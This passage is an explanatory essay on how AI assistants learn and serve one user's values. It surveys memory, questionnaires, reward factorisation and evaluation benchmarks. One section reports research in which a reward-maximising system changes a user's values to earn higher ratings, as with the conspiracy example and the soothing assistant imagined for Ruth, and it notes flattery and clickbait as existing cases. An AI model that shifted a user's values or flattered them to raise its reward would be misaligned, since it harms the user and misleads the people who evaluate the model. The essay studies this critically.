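Calm reflection is not always enough, because people sometimes reflect from a bad position. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes adaptive preferences as those people form in response to their circumstances, typically by scaling back their desires to what they can probably get. Suppose Ruth has rented a damp flat for years because she could afford nothing better. She no longer minds, and tells her assistant that she doesn't care much where she lives. If the assistant took this at face value, it would never look for a drier flat.

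Breakey reports that the philosopher Jon Elster considered such preferences non-autonomous. If Elster is right, an assistant could discount Ruth's contentment without violating her autonomy. Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, argues that this approach picks out the wrong preferences, and that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of the good. That requirement conflicts with the premise that no outside party should decide what a good life is. Khader also warns that people who describe these preferences as a failure of autonomy are especially likely to discount the views of the deprived people themselves.

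According to a review of Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, if deprivation produced a preference, the deprivation needs to change, and there may be nothing wrong with the person's ability to choose. An assistant could apply this by telling Ruth that a dry flat nearby costs the same and leaving the decision to her.

This gives her an option without overruling her. Someone still has to decide that the assistant should bring up housing without being asked, and that requires at least a thin theory of what is good for people. Few people would object to the assistant mentioning damp, but many more would object if it kept suggesting that Ruth had learned to love her church because she lacked other company.

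### When an assistant changes the values it is learning

Carroll and colleagues study what happens when an assistant changes a user's values by serving them. The arguments so far leave this out, since they are about an assistant that finds Ruth's values and then serves them as they are.

In the usual mathematical model of such a system, the system takes an action a in a situation s, which leads to a new situation s′, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). Alignment training normally keeps R fixed. Carroll and colleagues replace it with R_θ, where θ stands for everything in a person's mind that affects how they judge an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The next situation and the next state of mind then both depend on what the system does:

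T(s_(t+1), θ_(t+1) | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

T gives the probability of each outcome. The system's actions can now change the person who is grading them.

In their main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his current standards but turns him into a believer, who gives +100 for each one after that. If leaving him alone scores zero, the system is level after two rounds and 100 points ahead after three. A system that maximises its total over three or more rounds will therefore convert Bob, even though he would have wanted it never to start. The team also proved a more general result for simple cases where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the changed person gives higher ratings in the long run than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change them.

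The same could happen to Ruth without anyone intending it. She rates replies low when they remind her about her drinking and high when they tell her not to be so hard on herself. Training on those ratings makes the assistant more soothing. A year later she drinks as much as ever and no longer minds. Her user profile now accurately describes her as relaxed about alcohol, so the assistant would pass a test of whether it understands her values.

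Holding the assistant to the values she started with would not be safe either. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that kept to his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Regular retraining may not help, because a user whose preferences the system has already entrenched will ask for more of the same. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an assistant pushes a man to fulfil his greatest ambition, which is to be a poet, and he becomes one but hates it.

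Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count, and found a flaw in every one.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old values or leave the person miserable |
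| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop any better |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the AI | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at the next moment only | Still permits clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
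| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of the person the AI could bring about | Often allows only inaction |

The last rule lets the assistant act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as inaction. The assistant cannot order the wine, because Ruth on Wednesday would object. Kanwal and Tran criticise the rule because inaction always satisfies it, so an assistant following it would probably recommend doing nothing in many real situations. They prefer to accept that an assistant will influence its user and to limit how it does so. One limit is that people should still endorse what happened when they look back at the end. On its own, this has the same weakness as the final-reward rule, since the soothed Ruth would endorse her year. They therefore add other limits, including one against manipulation.

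The examples in Carroll and colleagues' paper are deliberately simple and the numbers are invented, so they prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would. But the team points to chatbot flattery and clickbait in recommendation feeds as existing behaviour that fits the analysis. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends through changes of heart without a theory of how to do it.

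People often come to value something more after choosing it, and Kanwal and Tran report that this happens mainly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. This suggests that the loop would be strongest, and an assistant most likely to change Ruth's values, on questions she hasn't thought through. The assistant also has to guess the most on those questions.

An assistant can also come to misunderstand a user who hasn't changed. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes an imagined user who ignores a suggestion to rest and keeps working on a report, which the model takes as a preference for finishing the report first. The paper argues that some of this drift would remain even if the user were perfectly rational.

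### Three remedies and their problems

The most direct protection would be to let only the user revise the user's values. *On The Formal Definition of Alignment*, an online essay, proposes that an AI should supply accurate facts, valid reasoning and good plans, and leave the values to the person. When the AI and the person discuss values, each should be about equally likely to change position. The essay contrasts this with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal in which an AI works out what people would want if they were wiser and acts on that, even against their current wishes. A reader replied that the two ideas end up similar, because the essay allows exceptions for extremely dangerous values and its AI advisers also look ahead on people's behalf.

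A more serious problem is that people's values change when they learn facts. An assistant that knows forty true things about alcohol can shift Ruth's view by choosing which three to mention. She would still be the one making the revision, so the soothing assistant could pass this test. The rule also doesn't help on Tuesday evening, because "forget what I said in March" is a revision by the user.

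A related proposal, *How should AI alignment and autonomy preservation intersect in practice?*, would let people see and correct what an assistant has inferred about them, and would have the assistant disclose any nudges. These measures should catch obvious mistakes. But Lang warns that people who think a machine knows them better than they know themselves may accept a false description and then change to fit it.

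The second remedy is for the assistant to ask users what they want before inferring it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants "healthy living". An assistant could start optimising blood test results, or it could ask and learn that this person mostly wants to enjoy being active. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) discusses a similar rule that would require an assistant to get permission before acting for its user in a new way. Asking is clearly better than guessing when the stakes are high and the question is simple.

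But asking can also shape the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the well-known finding that people like a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. On Tuesday evening, Ruth would probably answer "Shall I get your usual red?" differently from "Do you want to keep to your plan tonight?", and the assistant has to choose some wording. It would also be asking her when her answer is least reliable.

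The third remedy is an assistant that argues back. Giubilini and Savulescu expect their artificial adviser to give unwelcome advice, and they count this as a strength. The adviser might tell a committed utilitarian that they should give away half their income. The utilitarian might decide to give a third, or conclude that people only have to help others when it requires little sacrifice. Either way, they have compared their principles with their intuitions and adjusted one to fit the other. The adviser could also warn people when they are in no state to decide. Giubilini and Savulescu cite research linking low blood sugar to aggression in couples, and suggest that a device could recommend putting off an argument.

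For Ruth, this could mean one sentence reminding her what she asked for in March and pointing out that she has had a horrible day. A good friend would probably do the same. But Lang points out that when a value is hard to live by, people can talk themselves out of it and mistake this for reflection. Whoever designs the adviser also decides which considerations it raises. Giubilini and Savulescu hope it would lead people towards less relativistic moral codes and ideally act as an adviser "and perhaps even persuader". That brings back the outside party that the autonomy argument was meant to exclude. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 18% of the answers they analysed objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users.

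Ruth could avoid some of these problems by choosing the resistance herself. On a calm Sunday, she could tell the assistant to accept orders for alcohol only a day in advance. When she asked for wine on Tuesday, it would offer delivery on Wednesday. The pleasure and the harm would both be in the future, so her sum would come to −1.2 again, and she would probably decline. Nobody would have refused her anything or tried to persuade her, and she could cancel the rule with a day's notice.

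Ruth could still walk to the corner shop. The rule also wouldn't stop the slower change in her values, because after her assistant had soothed her for a year, she could cancel the rule on another calm Sunday and sincerely want to.

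## How does an assistant learn what a particular person values?

An assistant can weigh Ruth's resolution in March against her order on Tuesday only if it has a record of both. Developers can build that record in several ways. The simplest methods add text for the language model to read, and the deepest change the model itself.

### Written instructions

Ruth can type a few sentences about herself into a settings page, for example that she wants short, blunt answers and is trying to drink less. The software adds these sentences to the start of every conversation. Ruth can read and edit them whenever she likes.

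Written instructions cover only the preferences a user thinks to write down. Guan and colleagues note that people are often unwilling to state their preferences, can't put them into words or don't know they have them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tested such instructions on PRISM, a dataset of feedback on AI replies from about 1,500 people around the world. Replies that followed a participant's own instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. A system that learned from choices between pairs of replies won 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. But AI models stood in for the participants, both to supply extra choices and to judge the results, which may have inflated the score of the system that learned from those choices.

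Gwern points out that each instruction a user adds takes up part of the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can consider at once, and may backfire. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software may replace the earlier part with a summary. If the summary leaves out "don't delete my emails", the assistant may delete them.

### Saved memory

An assistant with memory can keep notes about a user so that the user doesn't have to write them. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, takes notes on their preferences and feedback.

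In a typical system, a model picks out facts from a conversation and writes them as short notes. The software stores these notes outside the model and leaves the model itself unchanged. When the user sends a new request, the software adds some or all of the notes to the text the model reads. To find the relevant ones, it can convert each note and the request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then choose the notes whose numbers are closest to the request's.

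Each step can go wrong. The model might note Ruth's order for wine but not her resolution. The search can also miss a useful note. If Ruth asks for ideas for Friday with friends, the software may not retrieve the note about her drinking because her request doesn't mention alcohol. Gwern similarly criticizes retrieval for struggling when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

Notes also go out of date. Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) points out that a lasting memory mixes stable constraints with passing preferences, and becomes stale or wrong unless its contents are updated, corrected and retired. Ruth's profile should keep her peanut allergy for years but drop her request for one-line answers once her busy week is over.

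### Questionnaires

A questionnaire asks everyone the same questions, so it does not depend on what a user happens to mention. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used one based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His refined theory has 19 basic values, including tradition, achievement and caring for others. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart.

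The questionnaire has 57 items. Each describes a person, and respondents rate their similarity to that person from 1 to 6. The system averages the ratings for each value and compares each result with the respondent's overall average. A positive score means the value matters more to that respondent than most others do. The researchers had answers from 959 people in the United States and tested 152 of the profiles, chosen to be as different as possible.

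Most values have no bearing on a given request, so an AI classifier first rates the relevance of each one as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then calculates

s_v = u_v × r_v

where u_v is the user's score for value v and r_v is its relevance. The two values with the highest results guide the reply. Suppose Ruth asks whether to spend her bonus on a weekend away or on her church's roof appeal. With invented scores, the calculation might look like this:

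| Value | Ruth's score | Relevance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for others | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Tradition | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Security | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Pleasure | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

Caring and tradition would guide the reply, and the system would tell the model to give pleasure less weight.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried three ways of getting the chosen values into a reply:

- Prompting puts the names and definitions of the values into the text that the model reads.
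- Activation steering changes the model's internal numbers, called activations, while it writes. The researchers measured how these numbers differ between replies that express a value and replies that don't, then added the difference.
- Adapter training attaches a small set of extra parameters to a model that otherwise stays fixed. The researchers trained one adapter per value, using pairs of replies, to make the reply that expresses the value more likely.

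Steering and adapters worked better with the prompt than without it. The researchers used an AI model to help write 1,501 test scenarios, each built around two conflicting values, and used three main measures. Rank correlation is 1 when a reply emphasises the relevant values in the same order as the user ranks them, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the amounts of emphasis differ, and is 0 for a perfect match. A logic score from 1 to 5 rates how well the reasoning supports the recommendation. AI models rated both the values and the logic.

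| Method | Rank correlation | Divergence | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 0.176 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 0.172 | 3.95 |
| Prompt with all 19 values | 0.292 | 0.152 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with selected values | 0.372 | 0.141 | 3.81 |
| Steering plus selected values | 0.478 | 0.133 | 3.16 |
| Adapters plus selected values | 0.522 | 0.126 | 3.41 |

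Demographic facts barely helped, and a few relevant values worked better than the full profile. The methods that best matched users' values also lowered the logic score. Some of that drop may be due to the AI judge, since human raters scored the adapter method only slightly lower than the unpersonalised replies (3.88 against 4.10). People also noticed only a small change in values. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the presence of the targeted values at 4.62 with the selected-values prompt and 4.44 in ordinary replies.

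All the methods did worst on values such as power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's default training makes it cautious and considerate, which would make Ruth's generosity easier to reflect than a colleague's ambition.

Other questionnaires measure personality. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) used a person's answers to 120 items to adjust a model's activations so that it would answer further items as that person had. This requires no retraining, but it makes the model imitate the user, and an anxious person may not want advice from an anxious assistant.

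### Paired choices

People may find it easier to choose between two options than to rate dozens of statements. Watson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) switched to a short quiz in *Choice Vectors* after many users abandoned earlier versions based on chats and long surveys.

The quiz shows the user about ten pairs of statements. One pair contrasts tolerance for sarcasm with a preference for sincere, empathetic language, and the user's choice moves their score on that dimension. To turn the scores into behaviour, the system prompts the model for two extreme replies, such as a very warm one and a very cold one. It records the difference between the model's activations for the two replies and adds some of that difference to the activations when the model writes later replies. A separate graph can store explicit priorities, such as putting honesty before politeness in direct messages.

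In pilot trials with two small models, this changed the style of replies to a large share of test prompts, although other instructions sometimes overrode it. Ten choices can't cover much of a person's life, and the designers decide what to ask. If no pair in the quiz mentions alcohol, the assistant won't learn from it that Ruth wants to drink less. She also has to choose a statement even when neither fits.

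### A personal reward model

A personal reward model scores replies for one user instead of for everyone. Training a separate model for each person takes a lot of data, about 25 times as much in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments as their alternative, reward factorisation. This method assumes that people care about the same few qualities but give them different weights:

r(x, y; u) = Σ_k λ_uk φ_k(x, y)

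Here x is the request, y the reply and u the user. The function φ_k scores the reply on quality k and is the same for everyone, while λ_uk is the weight that user u gives to that quality. Adding up the weighted scores gives the reward, r. The logistic rule then turns a difference in reward into the probability that the user prefers one reply to another:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1; u) − r(x, y_2; u)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

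Suppose reply 1 scores 0.9 on directness and 0.2 on warmth, while reply 2 scores 0.3 and 0.8. Ruth gives directness a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of 1:

- Reply 1: 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.0
- Reply 2: 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4
- Probability that she prefers reply 1: σ(0.6) = 0.65

A second user has the opposite weights, 1 and 2. The rewards are then 1.3 and 1.9, so the probability of preferring reply 1 is σ(−0.6) = 0.35. A model of the average user would have weights of 1.5 and 1.5 and give both replies a reward of 1.65, so it would predict no preference between them, even though both users have one.

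To learn a new user's weights, the system shows the user pairs of replies and finds the weights that make the user's choices most probable. One choice is weak evidence. Suppose Ruth has one of the two sets of weights above, and the system starts by giving each set a probability of 50%. Each time she picks reply 1 in a pair like this, the odds that she has the first set rise by a factor of about 1.8. But she would pick reply 2 about a third of the time, which lowers the odds again. The system would need about 16 such choices on average to reach 95% confidence.

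Some pairs are more informative than others. Weights of (2, 1) and (6, 5) both give a reward difference of 0.6 for the example pair, so the user's choice between those replies cannot distinguish them. A pair in which one reply is both warmer and more direct would. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore choose each new pair to address the greatest remaining uncertainty about the user's weights. Fifteen choices between pairs selected this way worked as well as more than 40 choices between random pairs.

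A neural network learns the qualities from many users' choices between the same replies, by finding the qualities and weights that best explain all the choices together. Researchers then name each quality, for example "Informal vs. Formal", by comparing replies that score high on it with replies that score low. On PRISM, using more than about six qualities helped little. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, 2025) found that 21 categories captured over 89% of the variation in preferences between individuals, which gives some support to the idea of a short shared list.

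Once the system has the weights, it can generate several replies and pick the one with the highest reward, or use the reward to guide the model as it writes. In a test with 28 volunteers, Shenfeld and colleagues learned each person's weights from 15 choices. The volunteers then preferred the personalised replies to GPT-4o's defaults 67% of the time.

Most people provide little data, however. The PRISM dataset has only 5.7 conversations per user on average, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method represents a user's preferences as a range of possibilities instead of a single point. The range is wide when someone has made few or inconsistent choices, which keeps the system from being overconfident about what that person values.

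The new method predicted 95.1% of the choices made by simulated people who had very different tastes and were not in the training data. A single shared model predicted 90.5%, and the method from Shenfeld and colleagues predicted 81.1%, so poor personalisation was less accurate than none. On PRISM, the new method beat the shared model by less than two percentage points, 61.8% to 60.1%.

Other researchers try to learn from fewer user choices. *PerSPL* (2026) supplements a user's few comparisons with machine-made guesses about which other replies the user would prefer. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses a profile of the user's content instead of labelled choices, and matched the strongest reward-factorisation method on one benchmark.

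Collecting more of a person's choices may not be enough to learn what that person values. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. On Community Alignment, a large dataset of people's choices between replies, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The personal part didn't help even for users with more than 200 choices. For new users with only five choices, adding it made predictions worse by about 1.2 points. They found no reliable benefit on the PRISM dataset either.

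The method did recover individual tastes that the researchers had planted in artificial data, and its accuracy rose from 54% to 83% when they added an artificial preference to PRISM. Real users may have weaker preferences than the planted ones, or preferences that the formula cannot express, so the result does not show that everyone wants the same replies. But it suggests that some apparent gains from personalisation come from a better model of what people like in general. The test with 28 volunteers cannot rule this out, because it did not compare replies tailored to each volunteer with replies tailored to someone else.

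### Training a model on one person's data

The deepest method is to train the language model on a person's emails, chats and corrections. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make that person's words or preferred replies more likely. Keeping a full copy of a large model for every user would be very expensive. Guan and colleagues describe adapters that add less than 1% to the number of parameters and leave the original parameters unchanged.

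They list two main dangers. The model may overfit, learning accidents of a small dataset as if they were lasting traits. If Ruth's emails come from the year she moved house, her assistant may bring up removal vans when they aren't relevant. The model may also lose general abilities as it learns about her, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

Gwern thinks large models can mostly avoid forgetting if developers mix some general data into the training. A harder problem is that a model may learn a fact in only one form and fail to recall it when a question is worded differently. A model trained on Ruth's message about giving up weeknight wine might not use that information when she asks for a Tuesday dinner menu. Gwern proposes having the model rephrase the data, question itself about it and connect it with related documents during training.

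Gwern also proposes that the model interview its user. The main differences in people's personalities and moral values might take only kilobits to describe, about as much information as a short paragraph of text. If so, a few well-chosen questions could teach the model more than a huge archive of emails. This idea is speculative, and it applies better to broad traits than to particular commitments such as a tithe.

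Mistakes are also harder to correct when they are stored in the model's parameters. If Ruth's assistant has a false note in its memory saying that she likes wine, she can delete it. She can't delete the same mistake from the parameters, because no single parameter contains it.

### Conflicting values and changing tastes

In the reward formula, a user's weights are the same for every request. Ruth may want bluntness about her budget and gentleness after a humiliating day at work, but a single set of weights would blend the two. Poole and Jahanbakhsh select the relevant values for each request, which helps. But their classifier applies the same criteria of relevance to everyone, even though the same question may be about faith to one person and money to another.

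A weighted sum also lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. This is reasonable for tone, since a slightly cold reply can still be good if it is very clear, but it works badly for commitments. Ruth does not think of her tithe as something to give up whenever the alternative is convenient enough, so an explicit rule would represent it better. With steering, Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that the adjustments for two conflicting values may partly cancel out when a system adds them.

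Changing tastes make the shortage of data worse. If a system counts all of Ruth's past choices equally, it will be slow to adapt when her tastes change. If it counts only the last month's, it might have just ten informative choices to work from, and one bad week can distort the result.

### Inferring values from behaviour

Behaviour provides much more data than questionnaires, but it is harder to interpret. In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) described preferences along 90 dimensions and trained models on 1.3 million examples, mostly from Reddit. Their best models picked the preferred reply about 60% of the time when given a user's past posts or choices, and 91% when given a written description of the user. Giving one model the correct preferences raised its accuracy from 71% to 91%. They conclude that the main difficulty is working out what the user prefers,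 not writing a suitable reply.

The gap between behaviour and descriptions is probably exaggerated. An AI model wrote each description by comparing the same two replies used in the test, so the description contained much of the answer. The data also did not identify individuals, so the researchers created composite "users" by grouping posts and choices that seemed to express similar preferences.

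Their main illustration shows how such an inference can go wrong. Someone writes sarcastic comments on other people's posts about potty training. A parent then asks for advice about a daughter with learning difficulties, and a harsh answer counts as the one this person prefers. But how people talk to strangers is weak evidence of how they want an assistant to talk to them, especially when they need help.

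## How can one tell whether an assistant serves a particular user well?

An assistant can have an accurate profile of a user and still give her worse replies than one that has no information about her. It might mention her drinking when she asks for a pasta recipe, or leave out a warning because she likes short answers. A useful test therefore compares the replies she gets with the profile to those she would get without it, and somebody has to judge which are better.

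### What an average hides

Developers usually report one score for all their users. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested seven assistants on 1,000 requests from the logs of a large Chinese AI assistant. Each request came with a profile of its sender, including age, region, education and how often the person liked or disliked replies. The assistants answered every request with and without the profile, and a reward model trained on real users' behaviour predicted which reply the sender would prefer.

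Overall it preferred the personalised reply 45.2% of the time. The figure was 62.8% for users whom the team classed as expressive in their feedback and 38.1% for those who gave little, and Ruth could belong to any of the groups. Personalisation seemed slightly harmful overall because people who gave little or no feedback made up 65.6% of the sample and pulled the average down. Giving each type of user equal weight brought the result to 49.9%, which is almost no effect.

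An average score can also rise for reasons unrelated to personal fit. For example, an update that makes replies clearer for everybody raises every user's score, even though the assistant has learned nothing about any individual user.

### Recalling what the user has said

The simplest tests check whether an assistant acts on something its user has told it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) introduced one such test, PrefEval. In its standard example, a user says "I don't like jazz" and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans. A model that fails to use the earlier remark will probably recommend jazz clubs. The test places such remarks in long conversations over several sessions, and users sometimes only imply their preferences.

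Preferences also change. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) presents PersonaMem, a test with 20 invented people, more than 180 conversation histories and about 6,000 questions, some of which check whether a chatbot recognises a person's latest preference. The follow-up, *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), has over 1,000 invented people and more than 300 types of task. Its users mostly reveal their preferences indirectly, while asking for something else.

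These tests are worth passing, because an assistant that fails them would forget Ruth's resolution. But PrefEval's questions all involve a preference that matters to the answer, so a model that forced every stored preference into every reply could do well on it. Tests that reward following the latest preference have a different problem. When Ruth tells her assistant on a bad Tuesday to forget what she said in March, such a test would count ordering the wine as correct.

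### Predicting what the user would choose

In a harder test, a model must infer preferences that the user never stated. For *JARVIS-Bench* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues had 42 people log their meals, work, exercise, shopping and moods for 28 to 44 days. The participants also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and 54 language models tried to predict the answers. Each question had four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

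The best score was 55.0% when models used the logs alone, and 73.2% when they also received a description of the person and a deliberately vague summary of their survey answers. These scores may be too high, because about half of the events in the logs were machine-written additions, some of which contained clues to the answers. Removing the clues lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points in the condition with the most information.

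Random guessing is a weak baseline because people have a lot in common. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter one. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received each person's interview and survey responses, with the questions under test removed. It then predicted how that person would answer questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of attitudes.

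| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row matters because people don't fully agree with themselves. Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by this figure, which would give the best simulation a score of 92%. But the same sum gives 75% to someone who always picks the most common answer and has no information about the individual. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between those two points the model covered:

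(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

So the interview and surveys supplied about two-thirds of what could be learned about each person beyond the common answer. They did not improve predictions of how people played economic games with real money.

Another group of researchers found much smaller gains from detailed personal data. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a survey that asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions. Models built from the answers, known as digital twins, at first seemed accurate. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and misinformation, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The researchers scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's real answer, with 1 as a perfect match. The twins averaged 0.748, models given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, and models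 given no information about the person averaged 0.734.

The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart. Their answers correlated at 0.20 with people's real answers, compared with 0.15 for the demographic models. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without better accuracy. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. If a demographic model predicts 3 for both and the twins predict 3 and 5, the twins get the order right but are just as far off. The right order might be enough for a market researcher, but an assistant that serves only Ruth needs to get her own answer right.

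The two projects used different models and scoring, so their results are hard to compare directly. Still, the new studies look more like an assistant's work, since users keep asking it questions that no survey covered. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but performance stayed modest.

The twins were also more accurate for people with moderate religious attendance, and worse at distinguishing people on topics where one answer sounds more respectable than another. Both findings would matter for Ruth, who goes to church and drinks more than she would like. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a model predicting personality from a person's writing can have a low average error simply by staying close to the typical answer. Such a model serves unusual people worst, although they have the most to gain from personalisation.

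Even perfect prediction of a user's choices would not show whether she regrets them. If a model correctly predicts that Ruth will order wine on Friday, it gets full marks on the test whether or not she later wishes she hadn't.

### Asking real people

The most direct test is to ask Ruth which reply she prefers, but many "human" ratings come from people who have never met the user. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used real conversations to check three steps of personalisation: extracting facts about the user, choosing the facts that matter for a new request, and writing a reply with them. Hired annotators, not the users, judged the first two steps.

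An additional 22% of the extracted facts had problems when the conversations were real instead of machine-written. The most common fault was drawing conclusions from too little evidence, such as deciding from one translation request that someone "is learning French". Another time, the system took a fictional cover letter as evidence that its user had five years' experience in marketing. Models also marked 20–40% more facts as relevant than people did. Human judges found the finished replies no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, although AI judges widely rated them better.

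Giving an AI judge more information about the user may not fix this. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a trial in which real users rated research reports tailored to them. Four AI models then tried to predict which outputs each user had disliked. The models had the same papers and highlights as the users, along with six example judgements, but did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

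Users can judge tone and relevance better than anyone else, but their ratings also miss some problems. Ruth may rate a reply highly because it tells her not to worry about Friday. She also can't mark a reply down for leaving out something she has never heard of.

### Using models as users and judges

Testing with real users is slow and expensive, so researchers often replace them with software. Hong and colleagues built a simulated user that continues the conversation, rates its own progress and mood, and decides when to leave. They based its behaviour on about 136,000 real follow-up messages.

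A simulation can still introduce patterns of its own. Simulated users abandoned conversations with Claude Opus 4.8 more often than with any other assistant, but they also left satisfied most often with it. Two-thirds of its first replies ended with an offer to do more, and conversations with such offers tended to end early. The team warns that this may partly reflect the rules that determine when a simulated user stops.

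The same researchers also tested the judges on 800 pairs of replies where the real user's choice was known. Without a profile, general-purpose AI models agreed with the user 55–65% of the time. The team's specially trained judge agreed 76.9% of the time without a profile and 81.9% with one. The gains came mainly from pairs that differed in style. Profiles did not help judges recognise the user's current state or underlying need.

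Ten hired people agreed with the user 82.7% of the time without seeing a profile. So on this benchmark, a stranger with good judgement could usually tell which reply the user would choose. Personal taste can therefore make little difference, and a high score is weak evidence that a judge has understood anything particular to one person.

AI judges can also mistake the appearance of personalisation for the real thing. *APM* (2026) told a model to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about anyone. The personalisation score the model received from an AI judge rose by 369%.

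### The stranger's-profile comparison

The best check on such illusions is to give the assistant somebody else's profile. Suppose that Ruth compares pairs of replies without knowing how the assistant produced them. All the numbers in this example are invented. Replies written with her profile beat generic replies 70% of the time, which looks like a gain of 20 points over an even split. Replies written with a stranger's profile beat generic replies 62% of the time. The gain then divides as follows:

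- 62 − 50 = 12 points from using any profile
- 70 − 62 = 8 points from using Ruth's

A stranger's profile might help an assistant serve Ruth better even if the assistant knows nothing about her, either because the profile makes its answers more specific or because the stranger also likes direct answers.

The result depends on which stranger's profile is used. If it belongs to a teenager who wants everything explained through football, the replies may be so odd that Ruth's own profile looks excellent by comparison. A fairer comparison would use the profile of another churchgoer who is cutting down on drink. If replies written with that profile won 67% of the time, only 3 points could be attributed to what is particular to Ruth.

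In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured this effect. Their model sorted news articles into 15 categories using six items from a user's history. They then replaced the history with several alternatives.

| Alternative to the user's own history | Lead of the user's own history |
|---|---|
| A random user's history | 10.1 points |
| A similar user's history | 3.6 points |
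| No history, in a model trained without any | 2.3 points |
| A mix of other users' articles on matching topics | 0.9 points |

Using a random stranger's history gave worse results than using none, so the usual comparison made personal fit look more than ten times as valuable as the strictest comparison did. Most of the apparent benefit came from the topics in the history. For users who were not in the training data, their own history beat a similar user's by only 0.65 points, and the margin of error included zero. Sorting news is a much narrower task than giving advice, but the result agrees with the earlier finding that removing the personal part of a reward model barely changed its accuracy.

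Other experiments found clearer evidence that information about the particular user makes a difference. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) compared an AI judge given a person's own past ratings with the same judge given other people's. The person's own ratings gave a negligible advantage with one example, but the advantage grew with more examples. On helpfulness, they worked better for 20 of 21 people. In a study by Hong and colleagues, a judge preferred generic replies 62.5% of the time without a user profile and 54.8% with the user's true profile. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of that shift, so a little over four of the 7.7 points came from the match between profile and user.

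Researchers are making these controls more precise. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses five kinds of replacement profile, including one that swaps in another user's records on similar subjects. Its human raters judge accuracy, style and overall preference separately, which can reveal when a reply sounds right but fails at the task. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) varies the user's stated identity and the preceding conversation independently to separate their effects.

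### How many ratings one person would have to give

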